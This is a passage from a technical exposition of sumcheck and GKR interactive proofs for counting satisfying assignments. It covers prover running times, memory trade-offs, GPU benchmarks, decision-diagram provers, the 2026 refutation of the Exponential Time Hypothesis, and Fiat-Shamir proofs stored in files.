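This gives the right values because the polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) uses this recurrence and finds that the total time is at most linear in the size of the table. The rounds fold $2^{n-1}$ pairs, then $2^{n-2}$ pairs, and so on, for a total of $2^n - 1$. Each pair takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition.

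### Products of several tables

The GKR protocol uses sums of products, such as the values of two gates multiplied by the factor eq. This product has degree 3, so a single table of products would not determine it. The prover therefore keeps a table for each factor, extends each factor to the point it needs, and then multiplies the results.

The sumcheck for the OR layer of $C$ began with the message $(3T - 1)(3 - 2T)(4 - 3T)$. This polynomial has degree 3, so to send it the prover needs its values at four points, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The next table shows how the prover finds the value at 2. Each row is one setting of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the three numbers in a cell are the factor's values at $x_1 = 0$, 1 and 2.

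| $x_2x_3$ | eq | First OR gate | Second OR gate | Product at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −6, 12, 30 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 120 |
| 01 | 8, −16, −40 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | −80 |
| 10 | 9, −18, −45 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −90 |
| 11 | −12, 24, 60 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 60 |

The products add up to 10, which matches the formula at $T = 2$. After receiving the challenge, the prover uses it to fold all three tables.

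In every cell, the difference between the first and second numbers is the same as between the second and third, so the prover can extend the factors using only additions. Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) found in *zkDuel*, a benchmark of sumcheck provers on graphics processors (GPUs), that this made the evaluation step 1.65 to 1.75 times faster with 256-bit numbers.

If a polynomial is a product of a few such factors, the prover needs only a constant number of operations per term. ZKProof, an initiative that develops standards for zero-knowledge proofs, therefore describes proving a sum as only a constant factor more work than computing it. The constant is small if the terms are already large field elements, but much larger for a circuit, whose gates handle single bits.

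### The GKR prover on all the copies

A naive GKR prover for the $2^n$ copies of a circuit would be far too slow, because the sum for each layer runs over every combination of a gate and two possible inputs. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) uses the multilinear extension of the wiring to skip the combinations that do not occur. The prover then takes $O(M \log M)$ time for a circuit of $M$ gates, which is $O(S2^n(n + \log S))$ when $M = S2^n$.

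The logarithm disappears if the prover uses the fact that all copies have the same wiring. In each layer, it runs the rounds for the copy variables $x$ first:

1. It stores one table of $2^n$ values for each gate in the layer below, with one entry per copy.
2. For each gate and each pair of copies, it extends the gate's two inputs to the four points, combines them and adds the result to the round polynomial.
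3. After each challenge, it folds all the tables, which halves the number of copies.
4. After $n$ rounds, one number per gate remains. The rounds for the gate labels $b$ and $c$ involve only these numbers, so they take very little time.

The honest prover takes time proportional to $S_i 2^n$ for a layer with $S_i$ gates, and $S2^n$ for the whole circuit of $S$ gates. It does roughly ten field multiplications per gate for each input. For a circuit of 10,000 gates, $S2^n$ is 10,000 times smaller than $S^2 2^n$.

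The overhead can be much smaller if the computation has more structure. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) gives a protocol for matrix multiplication in which the prover multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices by any method and then does only $O(n^2)$ further work for the proof. As $n$ grows, that extra work becomes negligible compared with the multiplication.

### When the tables do not fit in memory

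With 40 inputs, a single gate has a table of $2^{40}$ entries. The table takes 17.6 terabytes if each entry is stored in 16 bytes, enough for a field element modulo a 127-bit prime. Before the first challenge, the entries are bits, so the table can be stored in 137 gigabytes. The first fold halves the number of entries but turns them into field elements, so the table grows to 8.8 terabytes.

The prover doesn't have to store the tables, because it can recompute any gate value by running the circuit. After $j$ folds, each table entry is a weighted sum of $2^j$ original entries, and the challenges determine the weights. A streaming prover goes through all the inputs in every round and computes each folded entry just before using it. It needs very little memory, but makes $n$ passes over the inputs instead of one.

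Chiesa, Fedele and colleagues (2024), in *A Time-Space Tradeoff for the Sumcheck Prover*, describe two earlier algorithms, one that used logarithmic space but more than linear time, and one that used linear time but also linear space. For the sum of a single multilinear polynomial with $N = 2^n$ terms, Baweja, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Space Trade-Offs for Sumcheck*, achieve time $O(kN)$ with space $O(N^{1/k})$ for any $k \geq 1$. They also prove lower bounds showing that this trade-off is essentially the best possible for a class of provers that contains all the known ones.

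A prover with $k = 2$ and 40 variables can work in two passes over the inputs. In the first, it adds up the terms for each setting of the first 20 variables, which gives a table of $2^{20}$ partial sums. Folding this table produces the first 20 messages. In the second pass, it uses the 20 challenges as weights to build another table of $2^{20}$ entries for the last 20 variables. Each table takes 17 megabytes, while a full table of $2^{40}$ entries would take 17.6 terabytes.

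This shortcut does not work directly for the products in GKR, because a sum of products no longer has degree 1 in the remaining variables. The prover can instead stream the early rounds and switch to stored tables once those fit in memory. After 20 of 40 rounds, the tables for a layer of 500 gates take 8.4 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU. Streaming requires extra passes, but the original gate values are bits, so the prover only adds up the weights of the inputs on which a gate outputs 1, without multiplying anything.

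### How the size of the field affects the cost

Multiplication becomes much slower as the numbers get longer. Narang and colleagues store a 256-bit number as eight 32-bit pieces, so multiplying two of them takes 64 small multiplications, plus carries and reduction modulo $p$. A 61-bit number needs only two pieces, so multiplying two of them takes four small multiplications. On the GPU they tested, memory traffic reached only 6 to 42% of its maximum in the evaluation step, so memory bandwidth did not limit the prover's speed.

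Cryptographers usually want a much smaller soundness error than a 61-bit prime provides. Many of their systems therefore do most of the arithmetic in a small field but draw the challenges from an extension field, whose elements are short lists of small-field elements. Bagad, Domb and Thaler (2024) rearrange the prover's work so that most multiplications stay in the small field, which cuts the number of slower extension-field operations by orders of magnitude.

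Extension fields help only partly with exact counts. In any extension of the integers modulo $p$, adding 1 to itself $p$ times gives 0, so a run of the protocol determines the count only modulo $p$. The prover still needs either a base prime above $2^n$ or separate runs with several small primes whose product exceeds $2^n$.

### Measured speeds

Narang and colleagues timed complete sumcheck runs on an Nvidia H100, an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. With tables of $2^{24}$ entries, or about 17 million, and 256-bit numbers, the geometric mean over 24 different polynomials was 74 milliseconds. Times varied widely because the polynomials have degrees from 2 to 7 and use between 2 and 22 tables. A group of three relatively simple polynomials, from the proof system Spartan and similar work, took 17 milliseconds, while the slowest polynomial took 389. The published figures for zkPHIRE, a specialized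 chip design for sumcheck, are 16 milliseconds on average and 6 for the simple group.

GPU memory limited how large the tables could be. The benchmark keeps two folding buffers for each table, so with 256-bit numbers, three tables of $2^{28}$ entries take 77 gigabytes. Only four of the benchmark's 25 polynomials fit on the GPU with tables of that length.

On ordinary processors, the work divides well among many threads. *StateSync-GKR* (2026) measured a GKR prover on up to 192 threads. With all 192 running, each thread took about 1.2 times as long per proof as a single thread running alone, largely because the processor lowered its clock speed from 4.5 to about 3.8 gigahertz. The 192 threads therefore did the work of about 160. Efficiency fell to 66–70% for a batch of 768 proofs, mainly because the batch was not complete until its last proof finished.

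The prover can handle larger computations if it only has to cover one input. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use sumcheck to prove the main operations of language models on a text of 512 tokens. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The verifier needed less than half a second. For a count, the prover has to cover every possible input, so a count for even a tiny circuit can take far more work to prove than one run of a large network.

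### The price of a proof for 10,000 gates

The H100 measurements give a rough estimate of the prover's work for a circuit with $S = 10{,}000$ gates. The gate equation in GKR multiplies at most three tables, so the simple group of polynomials is the closest match. For that group, one GPU processes $2^{24}$ entries in 17 milliseconds, or about a billion gate values per second.

Counting without a proof is much faster, because one machine instruction can evaluate a gate on 32 inputs at once. Each of the H100's 114 processor units can execute 64 such instructions per clock cycle, so at 1.7 gigahertz the theoretical maximum is about $4 \times 10^{14}$ gate evaluations per second. The counting times in the table are based on a quarter of that rate. Both time columns are for one GPU, and the proof times leave out the extra passes needed when memory runs short.

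| $n$ | Inputs | Count only | GKR proof | Table for one gate (16-byte entries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 million | 0.1 milliseconds | 11 seconds | 17 megabytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 0.1 seconds | 3 hours | 17 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2 minutes | 130 days | 17.6 terabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 31 hours | 360 years | 18 petabytes |
| 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 58 years | 6 million years | 295 exabytes |

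Producing the proof takes about 100,000 times as long as counting by enumeration. For each gate and input, the prover's ten 256-bit multiplications need well over a thousand machine instructions, while enumeration needs 1/32 of an instruction. This accounts for a factor of about 40,000, and carries, memory access and other overheads plausibly explain the rest.

Each additional input doubles both the proving time and the counting time, so proving a count takes about as long as computing one for a circuit with 17 more inputs. For circuits small enough to use it, a 61-bit prime could reduce the number of small multiplications by a factor of 16, which would lower the 17 to as few as 13.

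Adding hardware reduces the proving time proportionally, because the copies are almost independent. A thousand GPUs would prove the 40-input count in about three hours and the 50-input count in a little over four months. For 64 inputs, they could compute the count in three weeks, but proving it would take 6,000 years.

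## Can the prover avoid going through every input?

The estimates so far assume that the prover visits all $2^n$ inputs. Counting programs are often much faster than this on circuits with some structure, and the algorithms of October 2026 are faster in theory on every large enough formula with short clauses. A prover cannot get these speedups just by running a faster counting program, because it has to supply other numbers after the count.

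### What the first challenge breaks

Counting programs save time because setting variables simplifies a formula. In $\varphi = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$, setting $x_1 = 1$ satisfies the first clause, so the program can delete it. The second clause then requires $x_3 = 1$, and $x_2$ can take either value. The program can therefore count two satisfying assignments with $x_1 = 1$ without trying all four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

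In the honest run modulo 101, the first challenge set $x_1 = 5$, which turned the clauses into $5 - 4x_2$ and $-4 + 5x_3$. The first is 5 or 1 and the second is $-4$ or 1, so no setting makes either 0. The program can't delete a clause or prune a branch. The four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$ contribute $-20$, 5, $-4$ and 1, which add up to $-18$, and a prover that skipped any of them would send a wrong message.

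After the first challenge, the prover's messages are sums in which every assignment has a weight from the field. The general obstacle, as Goenka and Jhanwar describe it, is that a fast counting method doesn't automatically compute such sums. The comparison circuit from the previous section turns each weighted sum into an ordinary count, but its extra inputs can make a fast program too slow to be practical.

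The prover therefore needs a counting method that handles arbitrary weights as easily as 0s and 1s. Binary decision diagrams have this property, and so do the algorithms from October 2026.

### Reading the messages off a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart for a Boolean function. Each node reads one variable and has two arrows, one for 0 and one for 1, which lead to other nodes or to the final answers 0 and 1. Every path reads the variables in the same order. BDD software merges two nodes if they read the same variable and have the same destination for each value, and it removes a node if both its arrows lead to the same place.

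The circuit $C(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$ needs only three nodes:

- The $x_1$ node leads to the answer 1 if $x_1 = 1$, and otherwise to the $x_2$ node.
- The $x_2$ node leads to the answer 0 if $x_2 = 0$, and otherwise to the $x_3$ node.
- The $x_3$ node leads to the answer $x_3$.

To find the output probability, we start at the bottom and give each node the average of the two values its arrows point to. The $x_3$ node gets 1/2, the $x_2$ node gets 1/4, and the $x_1$ node gets $(1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8$.

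The same three nodes also give the value of the multilinear extension $\tilde{C}$ at any other point. If the variable at a node has the value $r$, the node gets

$(1 - r) \cdot (\text{value at the 0 arrow}) + r \cdot (\text{value at the 1 arrow})$

At the point $(2, 3, 4)$, the $x_3$ node has value 4, the $x_2$ node has value $3 \times 4 = 12$, and the $x_1$ node has value $-12 + 2 = -10$. The table-folding prover also got $-10$, but from a table of eight entries. The averages in the count are the case $r = 1/2$, so using a challenge from the field takes no more work than averaging.

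Couillard and colleagues prove that this works for every BDD. They also show that for a fixed order of the variables, each multilinear polynomial that is 0 or 1 whenever its inputs are bits has exactly one BDD. If the prover leaves one variable free, the same calculation gives a polynomial of degree 1, which is the form a message needs. The work is proportional to the number of nodes.

### The polynomials of degree 2

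The verifier cannot evaluate $\tilde{C}$ alone, so it is not enough for the prover to be able to evaluate it. In CPCertify, the prover and verifier work backwards from the output gate to the inputs, lowering the degree after each gate. Before a reduction, the polynomials can have degree 2, which an ordinary BDD cannot represent.

Couillard and colleagues found that a BDD program already produces these polynomials as intermediate results. To combine two diagrams $u$ and $v$ with AND, the program starts with the first variable, $x$. It pairs the part of $u$ for $x = 0$ with the matching part of $v$, does the same for $x = 1$, and repeats this with the new pairs until only the answers 0 and 1 remain. Whenever a pair recurs, the program reuses the earlier result.

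If the program goes through the variables one level at a time, there is a moment after each level when the top of the diagram is finished and some pairs below are still waiting. We can treat a waiting pair as a node whose polynomial is the product of the polynomials for $u$ and $v$. When the program expands the pair at $x$, it replaces the product $uv$ with

$(1 - x)\,u_0v_0 + x\,u_1v_1$

where the subscripts give the value of $x$. This is exactly the operator that lowers the degree in $x$ to 1. Each level of the program's work therefore performs one degree reduction, and the unfinished diagrams, which Couillard and colleagues call extended BDDs, represent the polynomials before and after it.

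In the circuit $C$, the diagrams for the two OR gates both start with $x_1$. The waiting pair at the AND gate has the polynomial $(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2)(x_1 + x_3 - x_1x_3)$, which has degree 2 in $x_1$. With $x_1 = T$ and the other variables at 1/2, each OR diagram equals $(1 + T)/2$. Their product is $(1 + T)^2/4$, the message the prover sent in the CPCertify example. Expanding the pair at $x_1$ gives $(1 - x_1)x_2x_3 + x_1$, which is $\tilde{C}$.

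The program builds its diagrams from the inputs to the output, but the protocol runs from the output to the inputs. The implementation stores the last diagram for each gate together with a list of changes, and undoes the changes one by one as the verifier's challenges arrive.

If the BDD program needs $T$ steps to count, and $T$ is larger than the number of variables times the circuit's size, the prover needs $O(T)$ steps to build the extended diagrams and $O(nT)$ to answer the challenges. The factor $n$ comes from evaluating a whole diagram for every degree reduction. But successive challenges change the point in only two variables, so the implementation stores the other values and reduces the total to $O(T)$.

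### Experiments with blic

Couillard and colleagues put this prover into blic, a BDD library of about 900 lines of C++. The protocol takes another 400 lines. Anyone relying on the result needs to trust only the verifier.

They tested it on quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), in which "for all" or "there exists" binds each variable. Such a formula is either true or false, so its count is 1 or 0. Their circuits have an extra operation that sets a variable to a fixed bit, which lets them express "for all $x$" as the AND of the cases $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The experiments therefore use the same prover and protocol that exact counting would, but none of them certifies a count above 1.

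One set of tests used 172 false formulas from the 2022 QBF Evaluation, a solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. The solver CAQE, which produced no certificates, solved 98 of them. Of the three solvers that had to certify their answers, blic solved 96, PGBDDQ (which also uses BDDs) 91, and DepQBF 87. A regression line over blic's results puts the overhead of certification at 2.8 times the time needed to compute the diagrams. This is much smaller than the factor of about 100,000 between enumeration and a GKR proof, but the baselines are very different, because a BDD program already does far more work per step than a GPU that evaluates a gate on 32 inputs at once.

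The choice of formulas favoured BDDs. Couillard and colleagues left out another track of the competition because its formulas have many variables, and BDD solvers handle such formulas badly without further optimizations. The results therefore show that certification adds little when BDDs work, but they don't measure how often that happens.

The other test was a domino-placing game on boards of different sizes. The table gives the results for the true formulas. PGBDDQ writes a proof file, and a separate program checks it.

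| Board size | Solve and certify, blic | Same, PGBDDQ | Data, blic | Data, PGBDDQ | Check, blic | Check, PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.7 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 20 | 0.54 s | 83 s | 12 MiB | 199 MiB | 0.07 s | 80 s |
| 40 | 25 s | 4,864 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

For the largest board, the verifier took less than a second, while checking the proof file took almost an hour and a half. The gap is partly because PGBDDQ and its checker are Python programs and the proof file is plain text. DepQBF solved only one of the ten instances in two hours.

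blic lost its advantage on two families of formulas with many variables but very small diagrams. The verifier's work depends on the number of variables and the size of the circuit, even if the prover's diagrams are tiny, so a written proof can be shorter in such cases.

The abstract gives an error probability of at most $10^{-10}$, but in the detailed results the bound reached $10^{-8.9}$ on the competition formulas and $10^{-9.2}$ on the domino game. Without one family of formulas, the bound for the competition stayed below $10^{-11.6}$. Running the verifier twice squares the error probability, so even the worst case falls below $10^{-17}$.

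### Large counts with a small prime

blic always works modulo $2^{61} - 1$, so it can't certify a count above that. Couillard and colleagues suggest a way around this limit that blic does not yet support. The prover first states the exact count, and only then does the verifier choose a prime at random.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 inputs and the prover's claim is false. The difference between the claim and the true count is a nonzero number of at most $2^{1000}$, so at most 16 primes above $2^{60}$ divide it. There are about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ primes between $2^{60}$ and $2^{61}$, so if the verifier picks one at random, the chance that the false claim holds modulo that prime is at most about 6 in $10^{16}$. The rest of the protocol can then use 61-bit numbers instead of 1,001-bit ones, and its usual soundness error adds to this chance.

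The same idea would help the GKR prover, whose work grows steeply with the length of the numbers. The prover must state its count before it learns the prime, because otherwise it could add the prime to the true count and still pass the check.

### When the diagrams become too large

A BDD needs a separate node for each distinct function of the remaining variables that can result from fixing the first $i$ variables. The diagram is small if there are only a few such functions for each $i$, and their number can depend on the order of the variables.

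Suppose a circuit tests whether two 20-bit numbers are equal. If the diagram reads the first bit of both numbers, then the second bit of both, and so on, it only has to track whether the numbers have agreed so far and the last bit it read. This takes three nodes per pair of bits, or 60 nodes for a function with $2^{40}$ inputs. If the diagram reads the whole first number before the second, it has to store all 20 bits, which takes $3(2^{20} - 1)$ nodes, or about 3.1 million. Each additional bit in the two numbers roughly doubles that count.

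For some functions, no variable order keeps the diagram small. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that a BDD for the middle bit of the product of two numbers needs exponentially many nodes in every order. Multiplication has small circuits, so a small circuit does not guarantee a small diagram.

The prover also needs a diagram for every gate, not just for the output. If a circuit multiplies two numbers and then ANDs the result with a constant 0, its output is always 0, so its final diagram has no decision nodes. A program that works through the gates in order still has to build the huge diagrams for the multiplication first.

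Even then, the number of steps stays within a constant factor of the table-based prover's. Each waiting pair after $i$ levels comes from at least one setting of the first $i$ variables, so there are at most $2^i$ of them, and fewer than $2^{n+1}$ per gate over all levels. In practice, memory runs out much earlier, and following the arrows of a diagram is slower than reading a table in order.

Modern SAT solvers handle many formulas on which BDDs fail. Couillard and colleagues call it an open question whether the solvers' methods also allow an efficient prover.

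### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

BDDs give no improvement over enumeration for the worst circuits. For a long time, most researchers also expected that no algorithm could improve much on enumeration for 3-CNF formulas, which have at most three literals per clause. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi stated this as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm that decides whether a 3-CNF formula with $n$ variables is satisfiable takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

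Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, after writing 14 million tokens without human input. An OpenAI model found one independently. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that result on 26 October and described the manuscript as raw research data that experts still had to turn into understanding. Both companies published proofs in Lean. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams would study OpenAI's proof, and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler ones. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification a month later.

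Wu and Wang restate Anthropic's theorem with both of its bounds. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses takes at most $2^E$ steps, where

$E = C \cdot \min\left\{\dfrac{9n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}},\; \dfrac{3m}{\sqrt{\log m}}\right\}$

and $C$ is a constant. The first bound refutes ETH, because its exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every $c > 0$. The second is better for sparse formulas, in which the number of clauses is at most a constant times the number of variables.

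The method, as Majdoddin explains it, divides the clauses into clusters, replaces each occurrence of a variable with a separate copy, and adds tests that all copies of a variable are equal. Each cluster gets a table with a 1 for every setting of its copies that satisfies its clauses and a 0 for every other setting. The count is the sum, over all settings of the copies, of the product of the tables and the equality tests.

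The algorithm arranges the clusters in a square grid and rewrites the equality tests as a sum of positive and negative terms. For each term, it can merge either the rows or the columns of the grid with little computation. It then applies the same method to the resulting problem, which has far fewer clusters.

Each additional level of this recursion roughly squares the number of clusters, doubling its logarithm, and multiplies the exponent by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. The exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of that logarithm, which is where $\sqrt{\log m}$ comes from.

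### From a fast count to a fast prover

The tables in this method can hold any integers, not just 0s and 1s, and Goenka and Jhanwar use this to get around the weighted-sum obstacle.

The polynomial of a 3-CNF formula is a product with one factor per clause. Whatever the challenges are, each factor still depends on at most three of the remaining variables, so a table of at most eight numbers describes it. The value of the round polynomial $g_i$ at a point $a$ is then

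$g_i(a) = \sum_{x} \prod_{j=1}^{m} w_j(x) \pmod p$

where $x$ runs over the 0/1 settings of the remaining variables and $w_j$ is the table for clause $j$.

Goenka and Jhanwar give an example modulo 37 with the clauses $(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2)$, $(\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$ and $(x_2 \text{ OR NOT } x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$, and a fifth variable that occurs in none of them. The first challenge is 2, and the prover wants the value of the second round polynomial at 3. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the clauses have these values:

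| $x_3x_4$ | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| 11 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The products add up to $-4$. The unused variable $x_5$ doubles this to $-8$, which is 29 modulo 37. The message has degree 2 because $x_2$ occurs in two clauses, so the prover needs two more values. The same calculation gives 4 at both 0 and 1, so the prover sends $4 + 2T - 2T^2$.

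With three clauses, the prover can add up the products by hand. For a large formula, it gives the tables to Anthropic's algorithm in place of the usual 0s and 1s, then reduces the result modulo $p$. With 40 variables, 160 clauses and a 61-bit prime, the intermediate integers may have almost 10,000 bits, but this affects the running time only by a polynomial factor.

The prover computes at most $n + 3m$ such sums, plus one for the count itself. For sparse formulas, its total running time is therefore

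$2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$

up to polynomial factors. The messages are the same as the textbook prover's, so the verifier's work and the soundness error do not change.

OpenAI's algorithm gives a slightly slower prover, with an additional factor of $(\log\log n)^2$ in the exponent, but it needs only polynomial memory. A prover that folds full tables must store $2^n$ entries.

### Why dense formulas resist

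A 3-CNF formula with $n$ variables can have far more clauses, up to about $n^3$. The prover's running time depends on $n + m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, so with $n^2$ clauses the bound is already much worse than enumeration.

The counting algorithms avoid this problem by first replacing the dense formula with sparse ones whose counts add up to the original count, a step called sparsification. The prover can't do this, because the verifier's final check uses the polynomial of the original formula, and formulas with the same satisfying assignments can have different polynomials.

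For example, repeating a formula squares its polynomial. The prover's correct first message for $\varphi$ is $(1 + T)(2 - T)$, but for $\varphi \text{ AND } \varphi$ it is

$(1 + T^2)(2 - 2T + T^2)$

Both polynomials equal 2 at $T = 0$ and $T = 1$, so both are consistent with the count of 4, but they differ at almost every other point. In the final check at $(5, 7, 11)$, the verifier would get 39 modulo 101 for $\varphi$ and $39^2 \equiv 6$ for $\varphi \text{ AND } \varphi$.

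If the two parties instead ran the protocol on the sparse formulas, a polynomial-time verifier might be unable to read them all, let alone check a count for each, because sparsification can produce more than polynomially many. Brunner and colleagues use a version with up to $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ formulas, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Goenka and Jhanwar leave open whether there is a direct algorithm for the weighted sums of dense formulas. Each table comes from a single clause with field elements in place of some bits, and a better algorithm might use this structure.

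### What the new prover does for circuits

A circuit with $n$ inputs and $S$ gates always leads to a sparse formula, because its Tseitin encoding has $n + S$ variables and at most $3S + 1$ clauses. Goenka and Jhanwar's reduction also works for other products of small factors, so the prover can use the encoding with a single factor per gate. Either way, its running time is

$2^{O((n + S)/\sqrt{\log(n + S)})}$

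The difficulty is that $S$ is now in the exponent. Each additional gate multiplies the bound by a factor only slightly above 1, but after thousands of gates the product of these factors is enormous. Enumeration takes about $S2^n$ steps, so an additional gate adds only $2^n$ steps.

As in the simulation of quantum circuits, the new method is asymptotically faster only if $S$ grows more slowly than $n\sqrt{\log n}$. A circuit of two-input gates needs at least $n - 1$ gates to depend on all $n$ inputs, so this condition allows only circuits barely larger than the minimum.

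The range is narrow even if the constant hidden in the $O$ is taken to be 1, which is far too optimistic. With 40 inputs, the exponent would be below 40 only for circuits with at most 63 gates, and with 1,000 inputs, it would be below 1,000 only up to about 2,400 gates. For 40 inputs and 10,000 gates, the exponent would be about 2,750.

### How large a formula has to be

The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin calculated the sizes at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best older methods, first as published and then with a series of improvements. Because the calculation includes only the largest term in the running time, the true sizes are larger.

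| Type of 3-CNF formula | As published | With improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clause per variable | $2^{33858}$ clauses | about $2^{420}$ clauses |
| 3 clauses per variable | $2^{275616}$ clauses | $2^{5227}$ clauses |
| 4.26 clauses per variable | $2^{552042}$ clauses | $2^{10766}$ clauses |
| Any number of clauses | $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables | $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables (estimate) |

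The smallest of these, $2^{420}$, is about $10^{126}$, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. The second row applies to circuits with many more gates than inputs, because their Tseitin encodings have nearly three clauses per variable. Even that row is too favourable, since the older methods in the comparison treat the gate variables as free, while enumerating the inputs doesn't require searching over them.

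OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger inputs. Szeider calculated the limit of $2^{131071}$ for the version with the better bound. The version that the paper presents first just tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. Majdoddin estimates that, for formulas with one clause per variable, the better version overtakes the older methods only at about $2^{4.4 \times 10^{10}}$ clauses.

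Even a modest reduction in the exponent requires an astronomically large formula, because each level of the recursion squares the number of clusters but reduces the exponent only by a factor of about 1.4. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm that merges clusters on a grid in this way can help with general 3-CNF formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, whatever its constants, so a practical version would need a different idea. Goenka and Jhanwar likewise expect no useful speedup for their prover at realistic sizes.

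### The hypothesis that remains

ETH no longer rules out much faster counting, but an older and weaker conjecture still does. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed this conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), in 1990. Under SH, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm decides in $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ steps whether a CNF formula of length $L$ is satisfiable.

The new algorithms are compatible with SH because they divide the exponent by roughly the square root of a logarithm, which grows more slowly than any power of $L$. Dividing by the logarithm itself, or by its tenth power, would also be compatible. An algorithm with exponent $L^{0.99}$ would refute SH.

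Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-CNF formulas, with the number of variables in place of the length. They prove a similar equivalence for #SH, the counting version that limits the honest prover. #SH follows from SH because anyone who knows how many assignments satisfy a formula also knows whether it is satisfiable.

Very short clauses would not make the prover's task much easier. If every clause has at most two literals, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether the formula is satisfiable. But Brunner and colleagues show that, under #SH, counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas takes more than $2^{(n+m)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps in the worst case.

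Some of Majdoddin's results suggest the same thing. In one class of recursive algorithms similar to Anthropic's, those that balance the two ways of merging the clusters, the exponent can shrink by at most a power of the logarithm. Such algorithms cannot refute SH, although a different method might.

SH does not apply to a particular circuit with 40 inputs, or to circuits with small decision diagrams. It is also only a conjecture, and ETH had stood for 27 years before the two models refuted it.

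## Can the proof be written down and checked later?

A recording of a sumcheck run convinces only the verifier who drew the challenges, because anyone can forge one. To make a file that other people can check, the prover can take the challenges from a hash function. The file is then a few kilobytes long, but its soundness depends on cryptography. Another method needs no cryptography, because each reader makes new random choices when checking the file, but the file can take gigabytes for just 40 variables.

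### Challenges from a hash function

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short, random-looking string of bits. Anyone can compute it, but nobody knows how to control the output except by trial and error. The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the verifier's coin flips with the output of such a function. According to MIT's notes, the transform works on public-coin protocols such as sumcheck.

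Choudhuri, Hubáček and colleagues (2019), in *Finding a Nash Equilibrium Is No Easier Than Breaking Fiat-Shamir*, write out the result for sumcheck:

1. The prover starts a file with the prime, the formula and the claimed count.
2. In each round, it computes the round polynomial as usual and adds it to the file.
3. It hashes everything so far, turns the result into a number modulo $p$, and uses this number as the challenge.

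The reader recomputes the challenges from the file and makes the same checks as the interactive verifier, including the final evaluation. The forged recording from earlier no longer works because its first polynomial, $25 + 57T - T^2$, fits the challenge 5, but the hash of that polynomial is almost certainly a different number. Changing the polynomial changes the hash again.

The hash must cover the formula as well as the messages. Otherwise, the prover could write its messages first, learn all the challenges, and then look for a formula that fits them. Several proof systems have had flaws of this kind.

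For a formula with 40 variables and 160 three-literal clauses, in which each variable occurs in 12 clauses, the prover sends 40 polynomials with 13 coefficients each, or 520 numbers. With the prime $2^{127} - 1$, these numbers take 8.3 kilobytes. The prover can reduce the file to 7.6 kilobytes by leaving out one coefficient of each polynomial, because the required sum of the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 determines it. For a circuit with 40 inputs and 1,000 gates, the file takes about 65 kilobytes with either the Tseitin encoding or GKR.

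### Trying many first messages

In the interactive protocol, the prover gets only one attempt. If a hash function generates the challenges instead, the prover can test a false message in private and discard it if the resulting challenge is unlucky.

Suppose a cheating prover wants to claim a count of 5, instead of the true count of 4, for $\varphi = (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) \text{ AND } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ OR } x_3)$, modulo 101. It can add $38(T - 2)(T - 3)$ to the true first message, which works if the hash gives 2 or 3. If not, it replaces 2 and 3 with two other numbers and tries again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2/101, so the prover needs about 50 attempts on average. Once an attempt succeeds, it follows the protocol honestly.

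The prover computes the true first message once, and each of these attempts then takes only a few multiplications and a hash. For the 160-clause formula modulo $2^{61} - 1$, each attempt succeeds with probability $12/2^{61}$, so the prover needs about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. A machine that makes a billion attempts a second would take six years, and a thousand such machines would take about two days. A 61-bit prime is therefore large enough for the interactive protocol but too small for a proof stored in a file.

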